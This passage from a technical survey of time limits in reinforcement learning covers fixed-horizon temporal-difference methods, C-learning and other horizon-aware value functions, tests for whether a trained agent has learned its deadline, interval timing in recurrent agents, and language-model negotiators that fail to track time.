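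The program therefore has to save the last observation before the reset. *Jaxnasium* (Ponse, Plaat and Moerland, 2026) describes a library that does this for more than 300 environments. The library reports terminations and truncations separately and stores the final observation alongside the new one. Zehnder's library instead requires the user to supply the value of the last state at every timeout.

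Linking one episode to the next can be valid. Pardo and colleagues cite a 2017 proposal by White that treats a series of episodes as one continuing task, with a discount factor that changes at the boundaries between episodes. Partial-episode bootstrapping instead keeps the discount factor constant and excludes the transition from one episode to the next.

When a timeout falls on the last step of a collection window, a program may add the last state's value twice, once for the timeout and once for the window. If episodes and windows are both 50 steps long, this happens at every timeout. Each round of updates then multiplies the old estimate by 0.99 × 1.02, which is slightly more than 1, so the estimate never converges. Zehnder avoids this by treating such a step only as a timeout.

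The last error in the table can occur even in a correct program. If every episode starts in the same state and lasts 50 steps, the agent may reach some states only at the timeout. It never acts from those states, so no update corrects their values, yet the values of all the earlier states depend on them. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states enough that a state reached at the end of one episode can come early in another.

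An agent's experience can be narrow if it always starts from similar poses. Reda and colleagues trained a simulated walker from nearly identical starting poses, then tested it from poses drawn from half of each joint's range. It scored 199, compared with 1,793 for an agent trained on that wider range. HalfCheetah lost nothing from narrow training, even when tested on the full range, probably because it settles into similar positions wherever it starts. The experiment measured the policy, not the critic, so it is only indirect evidence about values at a timeout.

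Varied starts also make the task harder. The walker scored 2,459 when it trained and tested from the narrow set of poses, and 1,793 with the wider set.

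## Learning values for many horizons at once

An agent can take the number of steps left as an input, or it can use partial-episode bootstrapping to remove the time limit from the values it learns. A third approach is to learn how much reward the agent can collect within h steps, for every h from 1 to some maximum H. A value function that takes h as an input or index is called horizon-aware. With one, an agent could work to a limit of 5 steps in one episode and 50 in the next without further training.

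### One step of experience, every horizon

Harada pointed out that treating each step of an episode as a separate copy of the environment wastes experience, because every copy has the same rules.

The alternative is to keep one table of Q-values per horizon and update all of them after every step. Reinke (2020), in *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, credits Harada with the recursion that links the tables:

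$$Q_1(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r], \qquad Q_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \max_{a'} Q_{h-1}(s',a')\,\right]$$

The Last Moment problem shows how much experience this form of backward induction can save. Suppose T = 1,000 and γ = 1, the step size is 1, and the agent updates its tables from the shortest horizon to the longest. It needs only three transitions, in this order:

1. One step in B earns −1 and leads back to B, so the values of B become −1, −2, −3 and so on down to −1,000.
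2. One jump from A earns 1 plus the value of B in the table below, which gives 1, 0, −1 and so on.
3. One stay in A earns 0 plus the best value of A in the table below, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on.

All 3,000 entries are now exact. An agent that treated each step's copy as separate would have to try almost every entry individually.

This saving disappears if the rules change from step to step. *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon* (1998) studies a separate version of Q-learning for that case.

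### Each horizon learns from the one below

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, developed the same idea into a general method that also works in tasks with no time limit. For an agent following a fixed policy, the update is

$$V_h(s) \leftarrow V_h(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V_{h-1}(s') - V_h(s)\,], \qquad V_0(s) = 0$$

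for each h from 1 to H. If the task terminates, the target is r alone for every horizon.

V₀ covers no steps, so it is zero from the start. V₁ is the average next reward, which the agent can learn without bootstrapping. Once V₁ has settled, V₂ has a stable target, and each longer horizon follows in the same way. In the one-state task, V₁, V₂ and V₃ settle at 1, 1.99 and 2.97, the values that a time-aware agent learns for its last three steps.

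The horizon h is the number of future steps over which V_h predicts reward, and it need not match the number of steps left in the episode. Even in an endless task, V₅ predicts the reward from the next five steps and V₅₀ predicts it from the next fifty.

Subtracting one horizon's value from the next gives the expected reward at a single future step. In the one-state task, V₃ − V₂ is 0.98, the discounted reward three steps ahead. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) use fixed-horizon learning to explain an action by predicting its outcomes step by step. An ordinary value function would merge those outcomes into one number.

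The subtraction works only if all the horizons share one policy. If each horizon has its own best policy, the subtraction compares returns from two different plans. In the Last Moment problem, the best return from A is 1 with either one or two steps left, so the difference is 0, even though the best two-step plan receives its whole reward on the second step.

### Why the estimates cannot run away

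Ordinary temporal-difference learning can diverge when it combines bootstrapping, estimates that share parameters between states, and training data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

The problem can arise with only two states. Suppose a single weight w determines both values, which are w for the first state and 2w for the second. Every reward is 0, so the correct weight is 0. The agent trains only on the step from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.99, the target for the first state is 1.98w. If w is positive, the target is above the current estimate, so each update raises both w and the next target. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and a weight that starts at 1 passes 10,000 within 100 updates.

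Suppose each horizon has its own weight, again starting at 1. The target for w₁ is 0, so w₁ shrinks by 10% with every update. The target for w₂ is 1.98w₁, which is also shrinking, so w₂ climbs to about 1.24 and then falls towards 0. The weight for each longer horizon follows the one below it towards 0. No weight appears in its own target, which removes the loop that caused the divergence.

De Asis and colleagues make the same argument for any value function that is a weighted sum of features. On average, an update changes the weights by α(b − Aw), which is stable if A is positive definite, the matrix version of being positive. The two methods have different matrices:

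$$A_{\text{ordinary}} = \Phi^{\top} D\,(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi, \qquad A_{\text{fixed horizon}} = \Phi^{\top} D\,\Phi$$

Φ contains the features of each state, D contains how often each state appears in the training data, and P contains the transition probabilities under the policy being evaluated. In the two-state example, the first expression is 1 − 1.98 = −0.98 and the second is 1.

They tested this on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state task from 1995 on which ordinary temporal-difference learning is known to diverge. All rewards are zero. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps with H = 100, the fixed-horizon estimates consistently converged to the correct values. The estimates looked unstable at first because all the horizons started with the same weights, which made the early updates resemble ordinary learning. The guarantee covers only eventual convergence, and estimates for long horizons can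 be far from correct before then.

The proofs for Q-learning need further assumptions. With weighted features, De Asis and colleagues assume that the policy collecting the data is fixed and that errors are smaller at shorter horizons than at longer ones. Their result for neural networks assumes that training reliably gets close to each target, which no one can guarantee in general. *Finite Horizon Q-Learning* (VP and Bhatnagar, 2021) later gave a full proof of stability for a finite-horizon version of Q-learning.

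The argument also depends on each horizon having its own weights. If one network produces all the values, an update to V₉ can also shift V₈, which partly restores the loop.

### The price of a long horizon

The method needs H value functions and H updates per step. Because of this computational load, Sutton did not test the procedure when he described it in 1988. De Asis and colleagues point out that modern hardware can run the updates in parallel.

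How large H must be depends on the discount factor. If no reward is larger in size than R_max, the error from ignoring everything beyond h steps is at most

$$|V_h(s) - V(s)| \le \gamma^{h}\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

In the one-state task, the error equals this bound. At γ = 0.99, the unlimited value is 100, and estimating it to within 1 takes 459 horizons. With 64 horizons, the estimate is about 47.

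For a fixed policy, the agent can reduce computation by adding up n actual rewards before bootstrapping, so that it needs to learn values for only every nth horizon. This takes n − 1 + H/n operations per step. With H = 100 and n = 10, that is 19 operations instead of 100.

The shortcut does not carry over directly to Q-learning, which needs the best action at every horizon, including the skipped ones. But the skipped horizons may not matter much. De Asis and colleagues calculated the best actions in 1,000 random 8 × 8 gridworlds and found that most disagreements with the 64-step policy were at the shortest horizons. They suggest learning the first few horizons one at a time and skipping after that.

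### Shorter horizons can work better

De Asis and colleagues tested fixed-horizon Q-learning in a slippery maze, where a random action replaces the agent's choice 75% of the time. Each step gives a reward of −1. The shortest route takes 14 steps, but slipping raises the best policy's average to 61.77. They tried horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 48 without discounting, and compared them with ordinary Q-learning using discount factors from 0.875 to 0.979, chosen to give similar average horizons.

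Over 100 runs, a horizon of 8 did badly, which is unsurprising because the exit is at least 14 steps away. A horizon of 16 did considerably better than 32 or 48. The discount factors all performed about the same. De Asis and colleagues think rewards far ahead are so random in this maze that counting them mostly adds noise, and that discounting doesn't remove all of that noise.

*Fast Non-Episodic Finite-Horizon RL with K-Step Lookahead Thresholding* (2026) applies a similar idea to tasks that run once for a fixed period, such as a course of medical treatment. Its algorithm looks only a few steps ahead and picks actions whose estimated value is above a threshold. The paper proves that the algorithm can learn much faster than standard methods, which estimate values all the way to the end.

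De Asis and colleagues ran their second control test on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. They used one neural network with a separate output for each of 64 horizons and compared it with DQN over 30 runs of 500,000 frames. The fixed-horizon agent improved more steadily and varied much less between runs. It was also far less sensitive to the discount factor than DQN, which diverged immediately with γ = 1.

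Neither agent in the main comparison used a target network, an older copy of the network that supplies the targets and is often used to stabilize DQN. Adding one helped DQN slightly, but it still performed much worse than the fixed-horizon agent. The fixed-horizon network shared its hidden layers between horizons, so the stability proof does not strictly cover it. Learning to predict 64 related quantities may also have given it better internal features, which would help even if stability were not an issue.

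In both tests, the agent always acted on its longest horizon. This is receding-horizon control, so neither test involved a deadline.

### The chance of arriving in time

Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, studied agents that must reach a goal, and replaced the sum of rewards with a probability. Their function C(s, a, g, h) is the chance of reaching goal g from state s within h steps if the agent takes action a and then acts as well as possible. It is 1 if the agent is already at the goal and 0 if no steps remain and it is elsewhere. Otherwise,

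$$C(s,a,g,h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\max_{a'} C(s',a',g,h-1)\,\right]$$

The best chance of reaching the goal within h steps never falls as h grows. With h + 1 steps, the agent can follow the best policy for h steps and then take any action on the last one. The extra step cannot undo a success in the first h steps, so the agent's chance of success is at least as high as it was with h steps. The best policy for h + 1 steps must do at least as well.

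This holds only for the best policy. Suppose three cells in a row are numbered 0, 1 and 2, with the goal at 2. A badly trained agent in cell 1 moves right if it has one step remaining, but moves left if it has two. If the agent moves right from cell 0 with two steps remaining, it is certain to reach the goal. If it does so with three remaining, it reaches cell 1, turns back and fails.

Naderian and colleagues argue that a hard limit also makes good actions easier to tell apart. Suppose a goal is five steps away and a wrong first move makes the trip seven steps. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, they give these values:

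| First move | Ordinary Q-value | C with h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.932 | 0 |

The Q-values differ by 0.019, so an error of 0.01 in each can reverse their order. The C-values can tolerate errors of almost 0.5.

This advantage depends on choosing the right horizon. With h = 7, both moves have a value of 1, so the function doesn't show which route is shorter. The agent therefore needs a rule for picking h. Naderian and colleagues use the shortest horizon at which the chance of success is at least a set fraction, such as 90%, of the highest chance at any horizon.

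### Fast routes and safe routes

Choosing h also lets a user trade speed for reliability. Naderian and colleagues show this on a frozen lake, a small grid with holes that end the episode. The agent moves in its intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips sideways. With h = 6, the minimum needed to reach the goal, it took the direct route and risked falling in, while with h = 24 it went around the holes.

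Two methods with no horizon input, hindsight experience replay (HER) and goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), each learned only one route. HER reuses failed attempts by treating the state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. In GCSL, the agent imitates its own past routes to each place it reached.

According to an appendix, however, C-learning did not always find the safe route, probably because the agent explored the direct route more often. Training also helped the agent by using distances supplied in advance to set the target to zero whenever the goal was too far away to reach in the steps remaining.

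Naderian and colleagues then compared the methods on three harder tasks, with five random seeds. One task is Dubins' car, a simulated car with a limited turning angle. In the other two, a robot arm moves a block and a robot hand turns a pen. Path lengths are for successful attempts only.

| Task | Method | Success | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins' car | C-learning | 86.2% | 16.5 |
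| Dubins' car | GCSL | 79.7% | 32.6 |
| Dubins' car | HER | 51.3% | 20.1 |
| Arm and block | C-learning | 99.3% | 8.5 |
| Arm and block | HER | 98.3% | 8.9 |
| Hand and pen | C-learning | 39.8% | 7.7 |
| Hand and pen | HER | 22.0% | 15.0 |

The gains are large on the car and the hand and negligible on the arm. In comparisons like these, C-learning can choose its own horizon in each state. The results are therefore evidence that horizon-aware values help an agent reach goals, but they don't test whether it can meet deadlines set by someone else.

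A version of C-learning that took a discount factor as input instead of a horizon succeeded 30.2% of the time overall on Dubins' car and 2.3% on the hardest goals, compared with 86.2% and 81.1% for standard C-learning. This was probably a harsh test of discounting, because training drew discount factors uniformly from 0 to 1. Nine in ten were therefore below 0.9, where a goal 20 steps away is worth less than 0.14.

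Another test supports Harada's point about reusing experience. Naderian and colleagues compared C-learning, which can pair any past transition with a new horizon, with an agent that stored the horizon as part of the state and learned only about its current horizon. C-learning reached the same performance on the arm in about half the time.

### The horizon as an input to a network

*Temporal Difference Models* (Pong, Gu and colleagues, 2018) was a close predecessor of C-learning. Its network receives a goal and a number of steps, and predicts how close the agent will be to the goal when those steps run out. Only the final distance counts. During training, the program pairs each stored transition with new goals and with horizons drawn uniformly from 0 to a maximum. Pong and colleagues tried several ways of encoding the horizon and found that a plain integer worked well enough.

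On five simulated tasks with three seeds each, the method learned about as fast as, or faster than, a method that plans with a learned simulator. Its final performance matched or beat that of standard methods that learn without a simulator. A low maximum horizon hurt performance, and a high one slowed learning.

Pong and colleagues report in their appendix that the robot trained on the HalfCheetah task, where the goal was a target running speed, tended to "jump" at the last time step. They say they would expect this from a finite horizon but not from standard infinite-horizon training. A likely reason is that a lunge can match the target speed at the last step, when it counts. They give no measurements, but the behavior closely resembles the Hopper dive that Pardo and colleagues reported with a different algorithm and robot.

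Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, make the horizon part of a command. The network's input includes a desired return and a number of steps for earning it, and its output is an action. The network learns by imitating past episodes. If an episode earned 50 over its last 30 steps, the action at the start of that stretch becomes an example of how to earn 50 in 30 steps. While acting, the program subtracts the reward from the desired return and 1 from the horizon after each step.

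A toy example in the paper shows how the right action can depend on the horizon. From one state, the first action gives a reward of 2 and leads to a forced step with a reward of −1. The second action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Both routes earn 1 in total, so an agent commanded to earn 1 should take the second action if the horizon is one step and the first if it is two.

Srivastava and colleagues found that a network can easily learn to ignore a command that the program adds to its other inputs. They made the command harder to ignore by having it multiply the network's internal signals. A LunarLander agent trained this way achieved returns that had a correlation of about 0.98 with the returns it was told to get.

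That test varied the desired return, so it does not show how well the agent followed the horizon. In another task, which pays 1 for every step survived, the horizon always equaled the desired return, so it carried no separate information. The horizon also has an unusual meaning in this method, because training used only stretches that ran to the end of an episode. A horizon of "30 steps" means that the episode ended 30 steps later, possibly in a landing or a crash. The agent therefore learns what to do when an episode is about to end, which is different from learning what to do when rewards will soon stop being counted.

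### Changing the time limit without retraining

Reinke tested the idea most directly by giving an agent new time restrictions after it had learned. The environment was a small grid with seven destinations. More distant destinations generally gave more reward, and the agent moved in a random direction 10% of the time. Reinke gave the agent nine objectives in turn, including getting the most reward with no time limit, within seven steps, and within five steps.

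Reinke built two agents. One used Harada's recursion to learn policies for 20 horizons, and the other learned policies for 45 discount factors. Both also learned each policy's expected reward and duration, then picked the policy that best suited the current objective. Across 100 runs, both adapted to each new objective immediately, while ordinary Q-learning needed about 3,000 episodes each time.

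The five-step limit separated them. The best destination under that limit was one that no discount factor would lead the agent to choose, so the second agent could not find the best policy. A simpler example shows how this can happen:

| Destination | Steps away | Reward | Value with discount factor γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5γ⁴ |
| Far | 9 | 10 | 10γ⁸ |

With a five-step limit, the middle destination is best. A discounting agent prefers it to the near one only if γ⁴ is above 0.8, and to the far one only if γ⁴ is below 0.5. No discount factor satisfies both conditions, but a horizon-aware agent chooses the middle destination for every h from 5 to 8.

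Reinke's selection rule applies the objective to averages, a weakness that the paper acknowledges. A route that takes three steps half the time and seven steps the other half averages five, so it appears to meet a five-step limit that it breaks half the time.

The objectives were new to the agent, but the limits of five and seven were within the 20 horizons it had learned. Naderian and colleagues and Pong and colleagues also report no tests with horizons longer than those in training. In the method of De Asis and colleagues, a longer horizon has no value function until the agent learns one, although the agent can build V₆₅ directly on V₆₄. A network that takes h as an input will output a value for any number, but nothing in training makes that value correct for horizons beyond the longest one used in training.

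### Which methods represent a deadline

A horizon acts as a deadline only if it counts down as the agent acts. Otherwise it is a moving window.

| Method | While the agent acts | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Harada | The horizon counts down | A deadline |
| De Asis and colleagues | The horizon stays at H | A moving window |
| Naderian and colleagues, horizon set by the user | The horizon counts down | A deadline |
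| Naderian and colleagues, horizon chosen in each state | The agent keeps choosing a new horizon | A preference for speed |
| Pong and colleagues | The horizon counts down | A deadline at which only the final state counts |
| Srivastava and colleagues | The horizon counts down | The expected end of the episode |
| Reinke, horizon library | The horizon counts down | A deadline |
| Reinke, discount library | The discount factor stays the same | A rate of discounting |

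More flexible forms of discounting blur this distinction. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) sets out a framework in which the discount factor can vary over time and between transitions. A deadline is a special case in which the discount factor is 1 until the time limit and 0 from then on.

A discount factor that depends only on the state is more limited, whether a designer sets it or the agent learns it. In the Last Moment problem, the discount factor in state A would be the same on every step, so the best action there would also be the same. Such a discount factor can represent a deadline only if the state includes the time.

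In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) study whether an agent trained to reach nearby goals can reach distant ones. They use "horizon" to mean the distance to the goal, not the time remaining, so their work does not solve the problem of untrained time horizons. They prove that, under some assumptions, an agent can reach distant goals if it heads for them exactly as it would head for a waypoint along the route. Such an agent does not need to know the remaining time. Without that information, however, it could not solve Queue of Cars, where the right action from the same slot depends on how many steps are left.

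## Checking whether an agent has learned the deadline

An agent can ignore the remaining time even when it receives it as an input, and an agent without that input can find other ways to keep time. How an agent was trained therefore doesn't show whether it has learned its deadline. A designer can test the trained agent in five ways: plot its value estimates against the time left, freeze its time input, shift that input, change the time limit, and run the agent past the limit.

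Suppose a walking robot was trained with a time limit of T = 300 steps and learned to dive forward at the end, as Hopper did. If the dive takes 20 steps, the robot should start it near step 280.

### Plotting value against time

The first test holds the robot's pose fixed, varies the clock input and records the critic's estimate. If the robot earns a steady reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an accurate estimate is about 95 with 300 steps left, 63 with 100 left, 18 with 20 left and 1 on the last step. The critic has learned the deadline if its estimates follow this curve, but not if they stay flat. Flat estimates should be about 75 if training counted timeouts as endings and about 100 if it bootstrapped at timeouts, so their height helps to explain why the critic didn't learn the deadline.

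The robot should pass through the chosen pose at every stage of an episode. The robot is never in its starting pose with five steps left, for example, so training does not correct the critic's estimate for that combination.

The clearest published example comes from Pardo and colleagues, who plotted agents' value estimates over a whole InvertedPendulum episode. The time-aware agent's estimates fell towards the deadline, while the time-unaware agent's stayed flat. A balanced pole changes so little during an episode that this is close to holding the state fixed and varying only the time.

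A falling curve shows only that the critic uses the clock. The policy may be a separate network that does not use the clock, so the test should also record action probabilities, as in the heat map for Queue of Cars.

If an agent has neither a clock input nor a memory, the same observation always produces the same estimate and action probabilities, so there is no change over time to plot. If it has a memory, the designer can save the memory's contents at different steps and pair each saved copy with the same pose.

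### Freezing the clock

The second test runs the agent normally but holds its clock input constant. The time wrapper in SB3 Contrib has a test mode for this. The documentation gives the constant as zero, but SB3-Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature* sets it to 1. On the wrapper's scale, 1 means that the whole episode remains and 0 means that time has run out. With the clock stuck at 1, a robot that uses the clock to time its dive should keep walking instead of diving. With the clock stuck at 0, it might dive immediately, but its behavior would be hard to interpret because it never had to act at that reading in training.

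The test mode is meant to detect memorized action sequences, which can form when every episode starts the same way and nothing is random. As long as the robot repeats its earlier actions, its pose on step 57 is the same in every episode, so the network can link the right action to the clock reading just as well as to the pose. In the extreme case, the policy amounts to a list of 300 actions, and the clock reading determines which one the robot takes. This policy can score as well as a real gait until something disturbs the robot.

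If the clock were frozen at 1, an agent that had memorized a sequence of actions would repeat the first one and soon fall. An agent that reacts to its pose and uses the clock only to time the dive would walk normally. A small push in the middle of an episode also distinguishes the two agents, because the one that memorized the sequence continues with the same actions after the push.

There seem to be no published results from freezing the clock of an agent trained under a fixed time limit.

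### Shifting the clock

Freezing the clock input can stop the robot from diving, while shifting it can change when the robot dives. For example, the clock could be changed at step 150 to show 20 steps left. If the robot dives immediately, the clock input controls the dive. If it still dives near step 280, something other than the clock input determines the timing.

A robot might also stumble because the clock reading is unusual for its position or speed. To check for this, the designer can change the reading in a way that should not matter, such as from 200 steps left to 150. If the robot still falls, the dive is not the explanation, and the robot may be using the clock to keep its place in a memorized sequence.

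The closest published experiment changed the speed of the clock. Jia and Chen (2025), in *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning*, trained a robot arm that received the remaining time and a "time ratio", which sets how fast the remaining time counts down:

$$T^{\text{left}}_{t+1} = T^{\text{left}}_{t} - \Delta t \cdot tr_t$$

Here Δt is the real time that passes in one step and tr is the ratio. With a ratio of 0.5, a clock that starts at 4 seconds takes 8 real seconds to run out.

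Jia and Chen first trained the arm to finish as fast as it could. They then copied that behavior into a network with the two time inputs and trained the network further with a penalty for finishing early or late. They also limited how violently objects could move when there was plenty of time, because otherwise the arm could finish on time by idling and then rushing.

In simulation, with 2,000 random setups per task and ratio, the arm finished sooner as the ratio rose and stayed close to its schedule. At a ratio of 1, the fastest setting, a real arm placed a cube in 3.25 seconds on average, compared with 6.24 seconds under an ordinary policy. It poured grains in 4.21 seconds instead of 6.34 and opened a drawer in 7.03 instead of 8.53. It also changed its technique under time pressure, for example by half-throwing the cube into the box.

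The timing of the action moves with the clock here, as it should if the clock drives the behavior. But the arm was trained with different ratios and rewarded for punctuality. A robot trained only with T = 300 hasn't had that varied training, and no one seems to have published results from shifting such a robot's clock.

### Changing the limit and running past it

The fourth test changes the episode's time limit, and the clock counts down to the new limit. With T = 600, a robot that has learned to dive with 20 steps left should dive near step 580. The first half of the episode is a weaker test because the clock then shows more than 300 steps left, which never happened in training.

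The result also depends on how the code scales the clock. If the clock shows the fraction of the episode remaining, the robot has learned to dive when that fraction is about 0.067. With T = 600, it would reach that fraction with 40 steps left and fall 20 steps too early. With T = 150, it would start 10 steps before the end and run out of time mid-dive. The scaling can therefore cause a badly timed dive even if the agent uses its clock correctly.

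In the last test, the clock is the same as in training, but the episode continues after step 300. The time-aware Hopper would generally have fallen, although Pardo and colleagues give no fall rate. The Hopper trained with partial-episode bootstrapping could hop for at least a million steps.

The designer has to choose what the clock shows after the limit. In SB3-Contrib's code, it keeps counting down, so with T = 300 it reads −0.5 at step 450, outside the wrapper's declared range of 0 to 1. Removing the environment's time limit to let the robot keep going causes a worse problem, because the wrapper then uses its default of 1,000 steps and the clock reads 0.7 at step 300. The robot would walk past its old deadline, and the designer might wrongly conclude that it had never learned one.

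### Keeping time without a clock

An agent may still track time when its input does not include the remaining time. Experiments on interval timing show that agents can learn to do this using a memory of earlier steps or something they can observe that changes steadily.

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) adapted a task from research on monkeys. The agent looks at a simulated screen and chooses small eye movements. A red cue flashes, followed by a yellow one 10 to 100 frames later (about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds). The agent must then wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. It earns a reward if its wait is close enough to that interval.

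The study compared two kinds of network over 15 training runs each. One was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a common recurrent design that carries information from one step to the next. The other was a feedforward network, which has no memory.

The recurrent agent was almost perfectly accurate, even on intervals it had not seen in training, including some outside the training range. Its memory worked like a counter. Activity rose between the two cues, fell after the second, and returned to its starting level when it was time to look at the target.

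The feedforward agent also learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately. Its waits varied more, and it tended to wait too long after the shortest intervals and not long enough after the longest. It did worse on new intervals too.

The agent kept time by moving its gaze. After the red cue, its gaze always followed the same path across the screen. When the yellow cue appeared, its gaze switched to another path that ended at the target. The gaze moved further along the first path during longer intervals, so its position recorded how much time had passed. A robot without a clock input could similarly keep time through its position on a track or a slow change in posture.

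Two variations show how easily an agent can use memory to track time. In the first, Deverett and colleagues gave the LSTM random weights and never trained them. The agent did as well as before, so its other layers only had to learn to read a signal the LSTM already produced. In the second, they computed the learning updates from stretches of only 10 steps, much shorter than most of the intervals. This badly impaired the feedforward agent but not the recurrent one.

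### A clock inside the network

*Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of an LSTM agent that had to mark regular intervals while watching a video. In the main version of the task, the agent had to choose the action "Interval" on every fourth frame and "Go" on the others. A correct mark scored +1 and a wrong or missed one scored −1, so the best possible score in a 20-frame episode was 5.

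The agent learned the task, and the activity in its memory rose and fell once every four frames. The main pattern of activity, which accounted for 56% of the variation, had exactly this rhythm. The units that most influenced the "Interval" action also had the strongest rhythm. Agents trained on intervals of two, three and five frames developed matching rhythms.

Pednekar and colleagues then tested whether the agent was relying on the pictures. It scored a perfect 5.00 on a blank video and 4.35 on a sequence of random frames. But when they trained new agents on blank, unchanging or random video, all failed to learn. The agent needed coherent video only while it was developing its clock.

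If removing a cue, such as the distance travelled, in a test does not change when the robot dives, the robot may still have used that cue to develop an internal clock during training. Internal clocks can also take different forms: Deverett and colleagues found a counter, while this agent had a rhythm. A designer who looks for only one of them inside a network could miss the other.

### Waiting for soup

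Both of those tasks rewarded accurate timing directly, but with a hidden time limit, the agent earns more by tracking the limit only if it can gain something near the end. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of test tasks closer to this situation. The agent moves around a tiny kitchen, puts an onion in an oven, waits for the soup to cook, and delivers it. Its input doesn't show how long the oven has been on.

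In the simplest task, the soup takes a fixed number of steps to cook, between 4 and 24. The agent earns a reward of 1 for delivering it and no extra reward for good timing. Checking the oven early carries no penalty, so an agent could try it on every step until the soup came out. Pednekar and colleagues measured when each agent started the unbroken run of attempts that ended with the soup. A start near the cooking time, rather than near zero, suggests that the agent was keeping time instead of checking constantly.

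The agents were trained with PPO, with four runs of each design. The designs included LSTMs, a network with no memory, and continuous-time recurrent networks, which are modelled more closely on biological neurons. For runs in which agents learned to deliver soup, the table gives the average step on which the final series of attempts began.

| Network | Soup ready at step 4 | Ready at step 12 | Ready at step 24 |
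|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 256 memory units | 3.96 | 11.96 | 23.73 |
| LSTM, 125 units | 3.98 | 11.46 | 22.75 |
| LSTM, 8 units | 3.39 | 12.50 | 10.85 |
| Continuous-time, 256 units | 1.97 | 8.83 | 16.92 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

The larger LSTMs waited for almost exactly the cooking time, even though constant checking would have earned the same reward. Agents with enough memory can therefore learn a duration even when they don't need it to earn the reward.

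The benchmark also counts how many different sequences of actions an agent uses while it waits. An agent that always takes the same steps back and forth may be using them to keep time, as the feedforward agent did with its eye movements. The larger recurrent networks used many different sequences, which suggests they kept time internally.

A second task requires the agent to tell two durations apart. The oven signals when the soup is ready, and the agent must deliver it to one counter after a short cooking time and another after a long one. Among runs that learned to deliver soup, 100% of those with the 125-unit LSTM succeeded at this task, compared with 97.9% for the 256-unit LSTM and only 8.3% for the network without memory. The successful agents could also sort cooking times they had never seen in training as short or long.

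An agent without memory did badly here, although one had learned the eye-movement task. This is probably because the cooking agent has to return to the oven and collect the soup before it chooses a counter. It could record the time in its position while it waits, but it loses most of that record when it walks back to the oven. In the eye-movement task, the agent's path led straight to the target.

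The intervals in these studies lasted at most 100 frames, so the studies don't show that an agent could count to 300 or 1,000. There also seem to be no published tests of whether a walking robot with a memory, but no clock input, learns to dive at its time limit. Without such a test, knowing that the robot has no clock input isn't enough to tell whether it keeps time.

### Knowing a limit without tracking it

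An agent may also know its time limit but not keep track of how much time has passed. In the negotiation experiment by Sehgal and colleagues, agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the chat version of GPT-5.1, closed 4% of deals when they were given only the total time and 32% when they were also shown the time remaining on every turn.

The agents made similar offers whether or not they saw the time remaining, but they accepted 4.5% of offers when they saw it and 0.6% when they did not.

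The agents' success under turn limits had already ruled out poor bargaining skill as the main cause. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the simulated speaking speed, the updates still raised the deal rate from 1% to 84% under a 30-second limit. In a harder business negotiation, the updates raised the deal rate from 0% to between 3% and 5% at the three longest limits, but these rates are too low to conclude much from.

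Two further tests checked whether agents had simply forgotten the limit or had not thought to track the time. In the first, agents were reminded of the total time on every turn. In the second, they were told to estimate, before each action, how much time they had used and how much was left. Each row of the table compares results that Sehgal and colleagues collected together.

| Model | Change tested | Total time stated once | With the change | Time remaining shown |
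|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Total time repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Total time repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Total time repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Told to track time | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Told to track time | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to track time | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Repeating the total time never worked as well as showing the time remaining, so forgetting it was at most a small part of the problem. In the second test, GPT-5.1-chat-latest could estimate the time well enough to close more than a third of its deals, but it usually didn't make the estimate unless told to. The same instruction did not help GPT-5-mini.

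The updates produced a statistically significant improvement in five of the ten model configurations. Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off closed about 31% of deals with or without them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed too few deals for the test to show much about how well it tracks time. These are all 2025 models, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones. Still, the experiment shows that an agent may not track a time limit even when its input states one.

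### A protocol for a walking robot

Suppose a designer has a walking robot trained with T = 300 and wants to know whether it follows a visible clock, infers the time another way, or acts without regard to it. Training two comparison robots helps. The designer can use a time-aware robot that is known to dive to confirm that the tests can detect a dive. To estimate how often falls happen by chance, the designer can use a robot trained with partial-episode bootstrapping that has no clock input or memory.

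For each condition, the designer runs perhaps 100 episodes from varied starting poses and repeats the set for several training seeds. Each episode should continue to step 600 unless the robot falls. The program records the forward speed, body height, action, clock reading and critic's estimate at every step. The designer then notes the steps at which the gait first changed and the robot fell. The designer should define a changed gait in advance, for example as a forward speed well outside the robot's normal range.

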